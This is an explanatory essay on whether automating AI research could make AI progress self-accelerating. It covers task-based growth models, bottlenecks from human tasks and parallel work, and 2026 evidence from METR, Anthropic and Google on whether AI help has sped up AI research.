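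Chiang denies that a program could keep improving itself, but agrees that civilisation as a whole does. Arabic numerals make multiplication easier than Roman numerals do, and calculus let later mathematicians invent more powerful methods. These advances gave people better tools for thinking without making them more intelligent. Chiang prefers to call this a technological explosion, and says that it needs people, "the more the better".

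This reply shows that the old loop was broader than the one Yudkowsky measured, and probably stronger. It even included a way to produce more researchers, because a richer society can support more people and educate more scientists. But people take decades to raise and train. Hanson pointed out that if developers could copy a human mind as software, they could turn computers into skilled workers almost immediately. Fully automated AI research would do something similar with AI systems. In the earlier numerical example, this link from software to researchers was much stronger than the loop through tools.

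Chiang anticipates this possibility but suspects it would cost too much. Only one person in several thousand gets a doctorate in physics, so a developer might have to create thousands of ordinary AIs to get one physicist, and perhaps billions to match humanity's rate of innovation. However, once developers have trained one capable model, they can run many copies of it. Those copies may think too much alike to replace a varied population of researchers, which would lower λ. We can't estimate by how much from human history, because people have never been able to copy their best researchers.

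Differing definitions hide some agreement. By Tyler's standard, recursive self-improvement has been happening for decades. Anthropic reserves the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without human help, and wrote in 2026 that "we are not there yet". Both can be right, because the feedback can strengthen gradually as people do less of the work. In Drexler's account of gradual automation, which also allows for this, removing one bottleneck brings only incremental change, but breaking all of them "would mean a revolution".

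## What changes as the remaining human tasks are automated?

Economists often model gradual automation by treating research as a set of tasks, such as choosing an idea, writing code for an experiment and interpreting the results. In these models, machines take over the tasks one by one, and people move to those that remain. The models can reproduce the steady progress that the continuity view describes, and they show what would end it.

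### Steady growth with more and more automation

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones (of the Jones law) developed the standard version in a 2017 working paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They wanted to explain why economic growth had stayed fairly stable through a century of automation. Their explanation assumes that tasks are complements, meaning that abundant output in one task can't fully make up for a shortage in another. When machines do some tasks very cheaply, the remaining human tasks become the bottleneck, which economists call the Baumol effect.

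A simplified example shows how this produces steady growth. Suppose research requires equal amounts of every task, the number of researchers is fixed, and machines do automated tasks instantly. Each year, machines take over half of the remaining human tasks. The researchers then have half as many tasks to cover, so they do twice as much research.

| Year | Share of tasks that people still do | Research output relative to year 0 |
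|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 |
| 1 | 50% | 2 |
| 2 | 25% | 4 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 8 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1,024 |

Output doubles every year, even as machines go from doing none of the tasks to doing 99.9% of them. In a study that counts only people, this automation would show up as better tools. This model would produce the earlier example's tool quality growth of 0.15 a year if the human share of tasks halved about every four and a half years.

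Growth in the example stays steady only because some human tasks always remain. If machines took over the last one, the number of people would no longer limit research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* notes that this is why Aghion and colleagues emphasise full automation as the condition for explosive growth. A long record of steady growth therefore can't show whether growth would stay steady after full automation. The example also sets the pace of automation independently of research progress, whereas in AI research, faster progress could speed up automation.

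### Microscopes and AI in the same equation

*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones 2025) applies the task model to research in any field. Machines in this model include microscopes, centrifuges and particle accelerators as well as AI. Telescopes outperform people at seeing, just as computers do at arithmetic. The effect of machines on progress depends on what share of tasks they can do, how productive they are at those tasks and how strongly the remaining tasks hold research back. A laboratory uses a machine for a task only if the machine gets more done per dollar than a person would.

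In this model, making machines 1% more productive raises the rate of progress by 1% multiplied by the machines' share of research spending. Suppose machines do half the tasks, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, and machines and people are equally cost-effective. The laboratory then spends half its budget on machines, so making them 1% more productive raises the rate of progress by 0.5%.

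If the machines become 100 times as cost-effective, progress becomes only 3.3 times as fast. The laboratory then spends just 9% of its budget on machines, so another 1% improvement in them speeds up progress by only 0.09%. Even infinitely good machines would make progress only 4 times as fast. If machines could do 90% of the tasks instead of half, the same hundredfold improvement would make progress 28 times as fast. Once machines are very good at their current tasks, extending them to new tasks helps much more than improving them further.

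The same equation can describe AI and earlier research tools, because a compiler and a coding agent differ only in which tasks they do and how well they do them. But Benjamin Jones treats improvements in machines as coming from outside the field. This is reasonable for most sciences. Discovering a galaxy, for example, doesn't improve telescopes. In AI research, the product is a research machine, so higher algorithmic efficiency (A) can raise both the number of tasks that machines do and their productivity.

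### A threshold before full automation

The simplest way to add this feedback is to assume that effort multiplies across tasks, a form economists call Cobb–Douglas. If AI has a weight of s in research effort, then:

effort = (AI labour)^s × (human labour)^(1 − s)

On a fixed stock of chips, AI labour grows in proportion to A while human labour stays constant. The Jones law then becomes:

growth rate of A = constant × A^(sλ − β)

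Progress accelerates if sλ > β, or equivalently if s × r > 1. With r = 1.25, AI's weight, s, must exceed 0.8. The table uses λ = 1 and β = 0.8, and holds s constant in each row.

| AI's weight in research effort (s) | Length of each doubling of efficiency relative to the last |
|---|---|
| 0 | 174% |
| 0.5 | 123% |
| 0.79 | 100.7% |
| 0.81 | 99.3% |
| 0.9 | 93% |
| 1 | 87% |

The pace of progress doesn't change abruptly when s passes 0.8. After ten doublings, the next doubling would take about 7% longer than the first if s = 0.79, and about 7% less time if s = 0.81. Measurements of AI progress are far too noisy to detect this difference quickly.

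In practice, s would rise as AI improved, and each newly automated task would add to research effort. Progress could therefore speed up before s reached 0.8, but the speed-up would fade if s stopped rising while still below 0.8.

The threshold also depends heavily on r. AI's weight would have to exceed 93% if r is 1.07, Tadepalli's estimate for frontier companies, but only a third if r is 3.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, which compares the strength of the feedback with how fast further progress gets harder. The threshold for acceleration depends on how AI research and development is organised, and need not come at any particular level of AI ability. If companies share improvements, the whole field can pass the threshold even if no single company would pass it alone. Rising difficulty can later end the acceleration.

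### Why the last tasks matter so much

The Cobb–Douglas form is a favourable assumption for AI because, with enough AI labour, effort can grow without limit even if AI does only a tenth of the tasks. Most models of AI-driven growth instead treat tasks as complements, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of about 0.5 to 0.67.

Suppose AI does 90% of research tasks at unlimited speed. If research requires all tasks in fixed proportions, output can rise at most 10-fold, as in Amdahl's law, because people can move all their time to the remaining tenth of tasks and do ten times as much of each. If tasks can partly substitute for one another, with σ = 0.5, the limit is 100-fold, because extra automated work also partly makes up for the limited human work. For example, thousands of automated pilot experiments could partly compensate for a shortage of human judgement about which idea to pursue.

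The general formula, which Tadepalli derives for tasks that are complements, is:

highest possible output relative to people alone = (human share of tasks)^(−1/(1 − σ))

| Share of tasks automated | Limit with fixed proportions (σ = 0) | Limit with σ = 0.5 | Limit with σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | about 370 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | about 134,000 |

Raising the automated share of tasks from 90% to 99% multiplies the limit on the speed-up by as much as raising it from zero to 90%. A company could therefore see a fairly modest speed-up from automating most of its research tasks, then a much larger one from automating the last few. The numbers in the table are upper limits. A company with a fixed stock of chips has limited AI labour, so its actual gain would be smaller.

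A bottleneck of this kind still allows a large burst of progress, though not a self-sustaining one. Suppose efficiency normally doubles every nine months, with λ = 1 and β = 0.8 as before, and research effort suddenly rises 10-fold and stays there. Efficiency at first grows ten times as fast, then slows as ideas get harder to find. By the time growth returns to its original pace, efficiency has risen about 18-fold, which is about three years of ordinary progress in 15 months. A 100-fold rise in effort would produce about six years of progress in 16 months.

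The bottleneck can also be in the software itself. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system that depends on two algorithms, only one of which AI can improve. If each uses half of the computing power, eliminating all the computation needed for the one AI can improve would only double overall efficiency. They expect AI to help most where people can check results easily, such as making a model run faster. But some of these improvements are limited. A kernel that already reaches half of a chip's maximum speed can only become twice as fast. AI progress could therefore meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration for a while and then stop meeting it, which they call a growth spurt.

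### Efficiency and capability

The model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* combines these bottlenecks with feedback from better AI. The basic Jones law implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli considers this implausible. In the paper's model, a given AI system cannot do some tasks, no matter how many copies a company runs.

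AI can improve in two ways in this model. Higher efficiency means that the same chips do more work on tasks that AI can already do. Higher capability means that AI can do a larger share of the tasks. A software intelligence explosion requires both of these conditions:

- Efficiency: each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles the amount of AI labour that the chips supply.
- Capability: each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles the limit that the remaining human tasks place on research.

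If efficiency improves fast enough but capability does not, the tasks that still need humans eventually limit overall progress. If capability improves fast enough but efficiency does not, a company has to spread the same chips over more and more tasks. Its AI researchers can then do almost anything, but their number grows too slowly.

An explosion can happen in this model without full automation, because the human share of tasks can shrink towards zero but never reach it. The model differs from the steady-growth example because automation speeds up whenever AI progress does.

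Tadepalli estimates how fast AI capability grows using METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. The calculation assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer. Under this assumption, a faster-growing horizon means faster automation, and how much faster depends on how much research work consists of long tasks.

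METR timed people on 96 software and research tasks. Among the longer tasks, the share of working hours in tasks above a given length falls by about 60% each time that length doubles. Each doubling of the time horizon therefore automates about 60% of the remaining human work. Time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of this growth to better software rather than more computing power. Better software alone would shrink the human share of tasks by about 69% a year. With σ = 0.61 and staff growth of 0.86 a year, each doubling of research effort would double the human limit about 3.5 times.

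The efficiency return is 1.07, so both central estimates are above 1, but the inputs are very uncertain. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, each drawing six inputs from plausible ranges. The efficiency condition held in 56% of them, the capability condition in 85%, and both in only 49%. That last figure depends on the ranges chosen and on the model being right, so it isn't the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80% of the simulations, which is a more robust finding.

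The capability estimate is less reliable than it looks, partly because it depends on just 15 tasks longer than four hours. It would fall from about 3.5 to 1.4 if either the trend were fitted to all tasks longer than one hour or research were assumed to require tasks in fixed proportions. With both changes, it would fall to about 0.5. METR's tasks also have a clear scope and automatic scoring, which much of research lacks. And a task's length may be a poor guide to its difficulty. An experienced researcher might need only five minutes to decide which of two projects to drop, yet this could be harder for AI than a day of programming.

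Anthropic's catalogue of 378 kinds of research task could measure capability more directly, but the company published only totals. The model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and the possibility of an explosion driven by AI that chooses research directions better than any person.

The published estimates of r correspond to the efficiency condition. They don't measure how quickly the remaining human tasks are automated, so before full automation, an r above 1 isn't enough to predict an explosion.

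### Feedback through chips and revenue

All of these calculations hold hardware fixed. The model by Davidson and colleagues adds feedback loops through other research sectors and the economy, and its growth becomes explosive if all the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. They find that bottlenecks don't change this result if tasks are automated fast enough, a condition that resembles Tadepalli's capability condition.

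Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) adds the values of r for each loop, a simpler rule based on mathematics by two of the same researchers. If r is 0.7 for software and 0.5 for chip technology, doubling cumulative research effort in both fields produces 0.7 doublings of software efficiency and 0.5 doublings of chip performance. AI labour depends on the product of the two, so it doubles 1.2 times. Progress accelerates even though neither loop could sustain acceleration by itself.

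Forethought thinks r is much higher for chip technology. It roughly estimates r at 5 for all inputs to chip research, then lowers this to 3 to count only the part that comes from thinking. It doubles the result to 6 because better chips also let developers train more capable models, then reduces it to 4 because chip improvements are getting harder to find. If human obstacles such as regulation don't interfere, Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at about 50% for software alone, 75% for software and chip technology together, and 90% if AI and robots also build the chips. It describes the work as a rough research note, so these percentages are best read as informed guesses.

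To predict a software intelligence explosion, a forecaster might remove the past contribution of better processors from r. They would need to restore it to predict an explosion that includes chip research. But adding a value of r for chips to a headcount-based value for software would count some of the progress from better chips twice, because the headcount-based value already includes it.

AI progress can also feed back through money. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a company with better AI can afford more chips and data, and they consider this effect already obvious. Part of the past growth in computing power was therefore a response to AI progress, although investors have funded more of it, based on their expectations, than revenue has. A calculation that holds hardware fixed omits this feedback.

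### Steps that must happen in sequence

A million researchers can't always work a million times as fast as one. Phil Trammell's report for Epoch AI, *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds.

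The Jones law has no such limit. The duplication parameter (λ) makes each extra researcher less useful, but with λ = 0.6, a million times as many researchers would still make progress about 4,000 times as fast, no matter how quickly the field was already moving.

Trammell therefore adds another input, parallelization technology, which includes anything that helps a field divide work, coordinate it and combine the results. One example is Anthropic's system for running teams of AI agents. Research effort then depends on the number of available researchers or the number the field can use at once, whichever is smaller.

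In the notation of the Jones law, suppose that the number of researchers a field can use grows with A^p, while the number available grows with A. If the field has more researchers than it can use, progress accelerates only when p × r is above 1. With r = 1.25, the possible outcomes are:

| How fast the usable number grows | What happens after full automation |
|---|---|
| p of 1 or more | Progress accelerates as the usual calculation predicts |
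| p between 0.8 and 1 | Progress accelerates more slowly |
| p of 0.8 | Progress stays exponential |
| p below 0.8 | Progress slows |

Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter constraint. If so, historical data contain almost no information about p, because the field could always use the people it had. An r below 1 would still rule out an explosion on fixed inputs in this model, but an r above 1 would no longer be enough to predict one.

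Sequential steps matter in AI research partly because a training run consists of calculations that must wait for earlier ones. Buying more chips lets a company run more experiments at the same time, but shortening each experiment takes faster chips or better methods. AI researchers also have to learn from each other's results and avoid duplicating each other's work.

Trammell also gives reasons why the limit may be less severe for AI. New copies of an AI researcher don't need years of training, because they can start with everything earlier copies knew and can share code and experimental records. This could produce a large one-time rise in the number of researchers that a field can use. AI researchers could also become individually smarter, which would help even if adding more of them didn't. Trammell expects automated research to produce a technological explosion in any case, but argues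 that past growth rates are a poor guide to its timing.

Experiments could help measure p. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed period. Researchers could then improve the tools for coordinating the agents and see whether larger groups become useful.

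Ord examines a related limit, the time it takes for an improvement in AI to contribute to the next one. Suppose this cycle takes 80 days of research and 20 days of training. If AI made the research instantaneous but couldn't shorten the training, a company could complete five times as many cycles in a year. If each cycle still raised efficiency by the same percentage, progress would speed up during the transition and then settle into exponential growth at five times the old rate.

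Someone who measured returns during the transition would find accelerating progress and might conclude that an explosion had begun. Ord argues that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about how progress will continue. Such measurements are still some evidence, as are trends in cycle length. A minimum cycle length doesn't by itself prevent acceleration. If efficiency rose by 10% in one cycle, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, progress would keep speeding up even if every cycle took a month, though it couldn't become infinite in a finite time.

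### Would full automation be a structural break?

A structural break is a change in the relationship between economic quantities that makes past data a poor guide to the future. In the task models, the same equation can describe a compiler that replaces one task and AI systems that replace all of them, so automated research doesn't require a new one.

The main change is a much stronger feedback loop. AI's weight in research effort was close to zero for most of the years the published estimates cover, and it would be 1 after full automation. A forecaster could in principle predict this change by using the Jones law with an accurate r and tracking AI's weight, but would miss it by extending the past trend in efficiency. If tasks are strong complements, much of the change could come near the end, when AI takes over the last tasks that hold research back.

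However, an equation that fits past data may be wrong far outside the range of that data. Staff at frontier companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year, which is little evidence of what would happen if the number of researchers grew a thousandfold. A limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once could have existed all along without affecting the data. Reaching that limit would look to a forecaster as if the equation had changed.

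A limit on parallel work is probably a more serious problem for forecasts than the stronger loop. Companies can measure AI's growing share of research work each year, but unless somebody runs experiments like Trammell's, they may not notice the limit until they reach it.

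## Did AI progress speed up as AI did more of the research?

If past trends already contain a feedback loop of constant strength, they should continue at the same rate. In the earlier numerical example, a fixed tool feedback strength of 0.29 gave steady efficiency growth of 0.52 a year. If the loop gets stronger, progress should speed up even if its inputs don't. In the example, raising the feedback strength to 0.6 with the same hiring would eventually lift efficiency growth to a steady 0.77 a year.

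If AI progress sped up as AI did more of the research, that is some evidence of a stronger feedback loop, but faster hiring, more computing power or a new training method could also have sped it up. Steady progress is ambiguous too, because growing help from AI might only have made up for ideas getting harder to find.

### The dispute over time horizons

The best-known trend to test for a speedup is METR's time horizon, which doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025 but every 131 days from 2023 on. The 196-day figure includes the faster recent years, so the doubling time before 2023 must have been even longer.

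Commenters in an online forum discussion of this trend disagreed about whether forecasters should add a speed-up from AI assistants to it. One objected that this would count the assistants' help twice. Research engineers were already reporting that AI made them more than three times as fast, and this commenter supposed that programmers' productivity had been growing exponentially for about two years. If so, the horizon would have grown more slowly without AI, and extrapolating the trend already assumes that AI's help will keep growing.

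Others replied that AI had so far sped up progress by only a few percent, too little to see in the data, but that the effect would become large if it kept growing. They also doubted the threefold figure. One, who programmed most days, reported a gain of about 1.5 times, or perhaps 2 in a good week. Another guessed that even a threefold gain in coding would speed up algorithmic progress by only about 30%.

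Both arguments are valid, but they assume different kinds of growth. The table compares them for a team with a fixed number of people. In the middle column, AI multiplies the team's output by 1.32 every year. In the last column, AI adds its own work to the team's, starting at 1% of what the people do and quadrupling each year.

| Year | Output if AI multiplies it by 1.32 a year (annual rise) | Output if AI's added work quadruples each year (annual rise) |
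|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 1.32 (32%) | 1.04 (3%) |
| 2 | 1.74 (32%) | 1.16 (12%) |
| 3 | 2.30 (32%) | 1.64 (41%) |
| 4 | 3.04 (32%) | 3.56 (117%) |

If AI multiplies output by the same factor every year, the trend stays straight however large the help becomes, so adding a speed-up to the trend counts AI's help twice. If AI instead adds its own work, the trend looks almost straight for two years and then bends sharply, even though AI's contribution grows exponentially throughout. A forecast that extended the first two years would miss most of the later progress.

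The evidence up to early 2026 seems to fit the last column better. In METR's early 2025 trial, experienced developers took longer with AI than without it. In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that coding models sped up the company's work by perhaps 15–20%, up from 5% six months earlier. These figures are rough and come from very different sources, but a 5% gain can't account for much of a trend that had already run for years.

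The objection about double counting also depends on when AI's help with research began to grow quickly. If that was in 2023, progress should have sped up that year, and it did. But the AI assistants of 2023 and 2024 seem to have helped too little to cause the speedup. Bigger training runs and the arrival of reasoning models are more likely explanations.

Anthropic's examples of the faster trend don't show a further acceleration. Claude Opus 3 managed four-minute tasks in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed tasks of about an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12-hour tasks a year after that. Task length doubled about 4.5 times in the first year and 3 times in the second, although AI did far more of the company's work in the second. Three models from one company are too few to show a slowdown, but they don't show that AI help sped up progress.

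Time horizons are also a crude way to detect the feedback loop. By the estimate used earlier, software accounts for 46% of the horizon's growth and computing power for the rest, so if software progress doubled in speed, the doubling time would only fall from 131 days to about 90. METR also found that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, close to the longest it could measure without new tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

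### What METR found at Anthropic

The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

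The published part of the case rests on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main numbers:

| Analysis | Rate since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1–2.9 times |
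| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later gains and mean that less of the acceleration is real. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would give little reason to doubt the acceleration.

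Outsiders can't check most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, because Anthropic redacted details that could help other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's models are also nearing the maximum scores on its benchmarks, and models that score well on well-specified tasks may do less well on messier work.

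The faster trend could also be a single jump. One large improvement would raise the average rate for a year without making the following year any faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit this explanation, with one jump at Claude Mythos and no other change in the rate. But METR's data include unreleased models, whose results continue to rise steeply after the jump. By Mowshowitz's account, the latest models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

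A forum user redrew METR's chart several ways to see how much depended on the trend lines (dprkay 2026, *dprkay's Shortform*). A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fit the data quite well. The fit is informal and uses a handful of points, some from models that METR could not name. Still, it suggests that part of the doubling was a one-off gain and part was a lasting change in speed.

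Anthropic's estimates were close to METR's. In the public version of its August report, the company said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026) considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

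Some forecasters had expected much less. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### How much of it was AI?

METR guesses that AI help accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this guess substantially uncertain. If the rate of progress doubled, for example, it would have risen by only about 20% without the extra help. METR's reasons for the guess are redacted.

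Hiring alone is easy to rule out as the cause of a doubling in the rate of AI progress. If software contributes 44% of progress, as estimated earlier, it would have to improve about 3.3 times as fast to double the overall rate. That would take almost 11 times as many researchers, assuming labour has half the weight in research effort and extra people never duplicate each other's work. This increase would have to come on top of the company's normal growth, which was already necessary to sustain the old rate of progress. Staff at frontier companies have grown only about 2.4-fold a year.

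Computing power is a little harder to rule out. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, but experimental compute is a separate input. A company could produce the same acceleration by raising both experimental compute and staff numbers to about 3.3 times their normal trend. That would be a huge change to make in a year, but a smaller one could explain part of the acceleration.

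The same kind of arithmetic implies that AI must be helping researchers enormously if it caused most of the doubling. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, sets out the steps in Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*:

- AI sped up software progress by a factor of about 2 to 3, allowing for uncertainty about the size of the overall speed-up and AI's part in it.
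- If labour and experimental compute matter equally, labour must have sped up by the square of that, or about 4 to 9 times.
- Faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner, so maintaining the new pace for several months may take about 10 times.

Cotra means that each researcher would do ten days of work in a day, which is worth much more than nine extra colleagues. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times from internal models, which seems to match Cotra's tenfold figure.

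I don't think this match is strong support, because the calculation is very sensitive to the weight on labour. The range for the second step falls to about 3 to 5 times with a weight of two-thirds, and rises to between 8 and 27 times with a weight of one-third. Staff reports have also been unreliable in the past, and were usually too high.

New training methods are the most serious rival explanation for the acceleration. The timing fits poorly with AI help as the cause, because the trend broke in late 2025, when Amodei's estimates put AI's effect on the company at between 5% and 20%. METR agrees that other factors probably influenced the acceleration at that stage. Anthropic credited the jump at Mythos Preview to human research. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* recounts that the company interviewed the people involved, who said the AI models of the time gave them no significant help.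 More training compute probably contributed to that jump too.

In a late-2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist proposes that reasoning training, rather than AI help with research, may explain the recent speed-up. OpenAI's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which developers train by rewarding correct answers to hard problems. Anthropic's scores showed no such change until late 2025, when they sped up by a similar factor. If AI help had caused Anthropic's speed-up on top of an earlier one from reasoning training, the frontier should now be moving at four times its original pace, but each company seems to have sped up only once.

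An explanation based on the switch to reasoning training fits METR's lower estimate of 1.4 for all developers, since that comparison includes OpenAI's faster progress from 2024. It fits less well with how much more of the work AI did at Anthropic in 2026. Reasoning training might also have started the acceleration, with AI help later becoming the main cause, which is roughly METR's view. Over the next year, the trend should be a straight line after a single bend if the switch explains the acceleration, but a strengthening feedback loop should keep bending it upwards unless something else holds research back. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration within a year.

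### Other developers

By contrast, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on a new model, finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research. Google says AI is automating some parts of the work but people remain involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), Google's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. The new model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

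In an interview published the next month, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). Both statements could be true, because if the work is getting harder, AI could contribute a lot to each new model while the overall pace stays the same. But the safety report deserves more weight because it describes a measured trend, while Kavukcuoglu gave no number.

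Google's steady trend makes it harder to treat Anthropic's speedup as a general effect of AI help. Google is also automating parts of its research, so it should have sped up too if those parts were the main bottleneck. Perhaps Anthropic has better AI assistants or uses them better. The two companies also measure capability with different internal indexes, so their trends may not be comparable.

Industry-wide growth rates can also mislead. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing 3–4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold, so growth in the total would speed up as Anthropic's share increased, even if neither company's growth rate changed.

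### Was the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

A doubling in the rate of progress doesn't by itself make the acceleration self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues calculated the 15% threshold in September 2026 from the condition that the product of three factors must exceed 1. They set the first factor, the return to research, to 1. They set the second, the response of capabilities to efficiency, to 6.5, based on the historical relationship between computing power and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assume that a doubling of algorithmic efficiency is worth as much as a doubling of training compute, which goes with about 4.5 more points. The third factor, the response of research effort to AI capabilities, must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15 per point.

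The comparison figure comes from the fourfold gain that Anthropic's researchers reported in March 2026, spread over the 16 points of progress since early 2025:

ln(4) / 16 = 1.39 / 16 ≈ 0.09

So each point went with about 9% more output, and the product of the three factors was about 0.09 × 6.5, or 0.56.

A loop at this strength can still speed up progress a great deal while people and computing power keep growing. Let G₀ be the rate of progress without AI help, counting growth in both efficiency and training compute, and let F be the product of the three factors. AI help then adds F × G to the rate, so G = G₀ + F × G, which gives:

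G = G₀ / (1 − F)

With F = 0.56, progress settles at 2.3 times the rate without AI help. So the same calculation that rules out self-sustaining acceleration also predicts roughly the doubling that METR measured. METR guesses that AI's part of a doubling is a rise to 1.8 times the old rate. If that rise lasts, it implies an F of about 0.44. If progress is still speeding up, the feedback loop is stronger than that.

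This shouldn't be too reassuring, because the conclusion depends on numbers that nobody knows well. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Gain needed per point | Estimated gain per point |
|---|---|---|
| Original calibration | 15% | 9% |
| AI doubled researchers' output instead of quadrupling it | 15% | 4% |
| Labour has only half the weight in research effort | 15% | 4% |
| Software efficiency grew tenfold a year instead of threefold | 7% | 9% |

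The last row uses another estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, which covers all kinds of software improvement. With only that figure changed, the loop would already be strong enough to sustain itself. The simulations in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* are just as sensitive to efficiency growth. None of the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth led to a software intelligence explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

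Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising. Informal reports from Anthropic's staff allow a crude check. If their output gain rose from 4 times in March 2026 to 12 times in October, and AECI rose at the 29 points a year that dprkay gives for METR's recent trend line, then each point came with about 6% more output. That isn't higher than before. But AECI points may not match points on Epoch's index, and the March and October figures came from different kinds of survey, so the check doesn't establish that the loop has stopped strengthening.

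### Data that would separate the causes

Companies could settle much of this with records they already have and a few experiments.

| Possible cause | What would isolate it |
|---|---|
| AI help | Giving similar research teams newer or older models at random, then comparing the improvements they find |
| Hiring | Staff numbers by role and seniority, instead of total headcount |
| Experimental compute | Yearly spending on experiments, separate from training and from running AI assistants |
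| New training methods | Training models of several sizes with last year's methods and this year's |
| Tuning to benchmarks | Testing old and new models on fresh tasks that no developer has seen |

Randomly assigning models would be the most useful, because it directly measures how research effort responds to AI capabilities. Earlier trials compared AI with no AI, which shows how much AI helps researchers in total. This experiment would compare two generations of model to show how much more AI helps as it improves, and only that additional help strengthens the feedback loop. It would have to run long enough for teams to finish real projects, since coding speed alone could be misleading.

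An easier test is to look at when progress speeds up. If AI help is the cause, progress should speed up some months after researchers first get access to a stronger internal model, once they have used it to develop the next one. If a new training method is the cause, the gain should appear in the first model trained with it. Public release dates are too imprecise for this test, because companies use their models internally before releasing them.

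Cunningham and colleagues mainly ask companies to report how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing, what share of research spending goes to each input, and what share of technical advances AI produces. METR saw Anthropic's estimates of algorithmic progress but could not publish them. Companies might release such figures after a delay, when they would be less useful to competitors, or give them to several outside evaluators who could check each other's conclusions.
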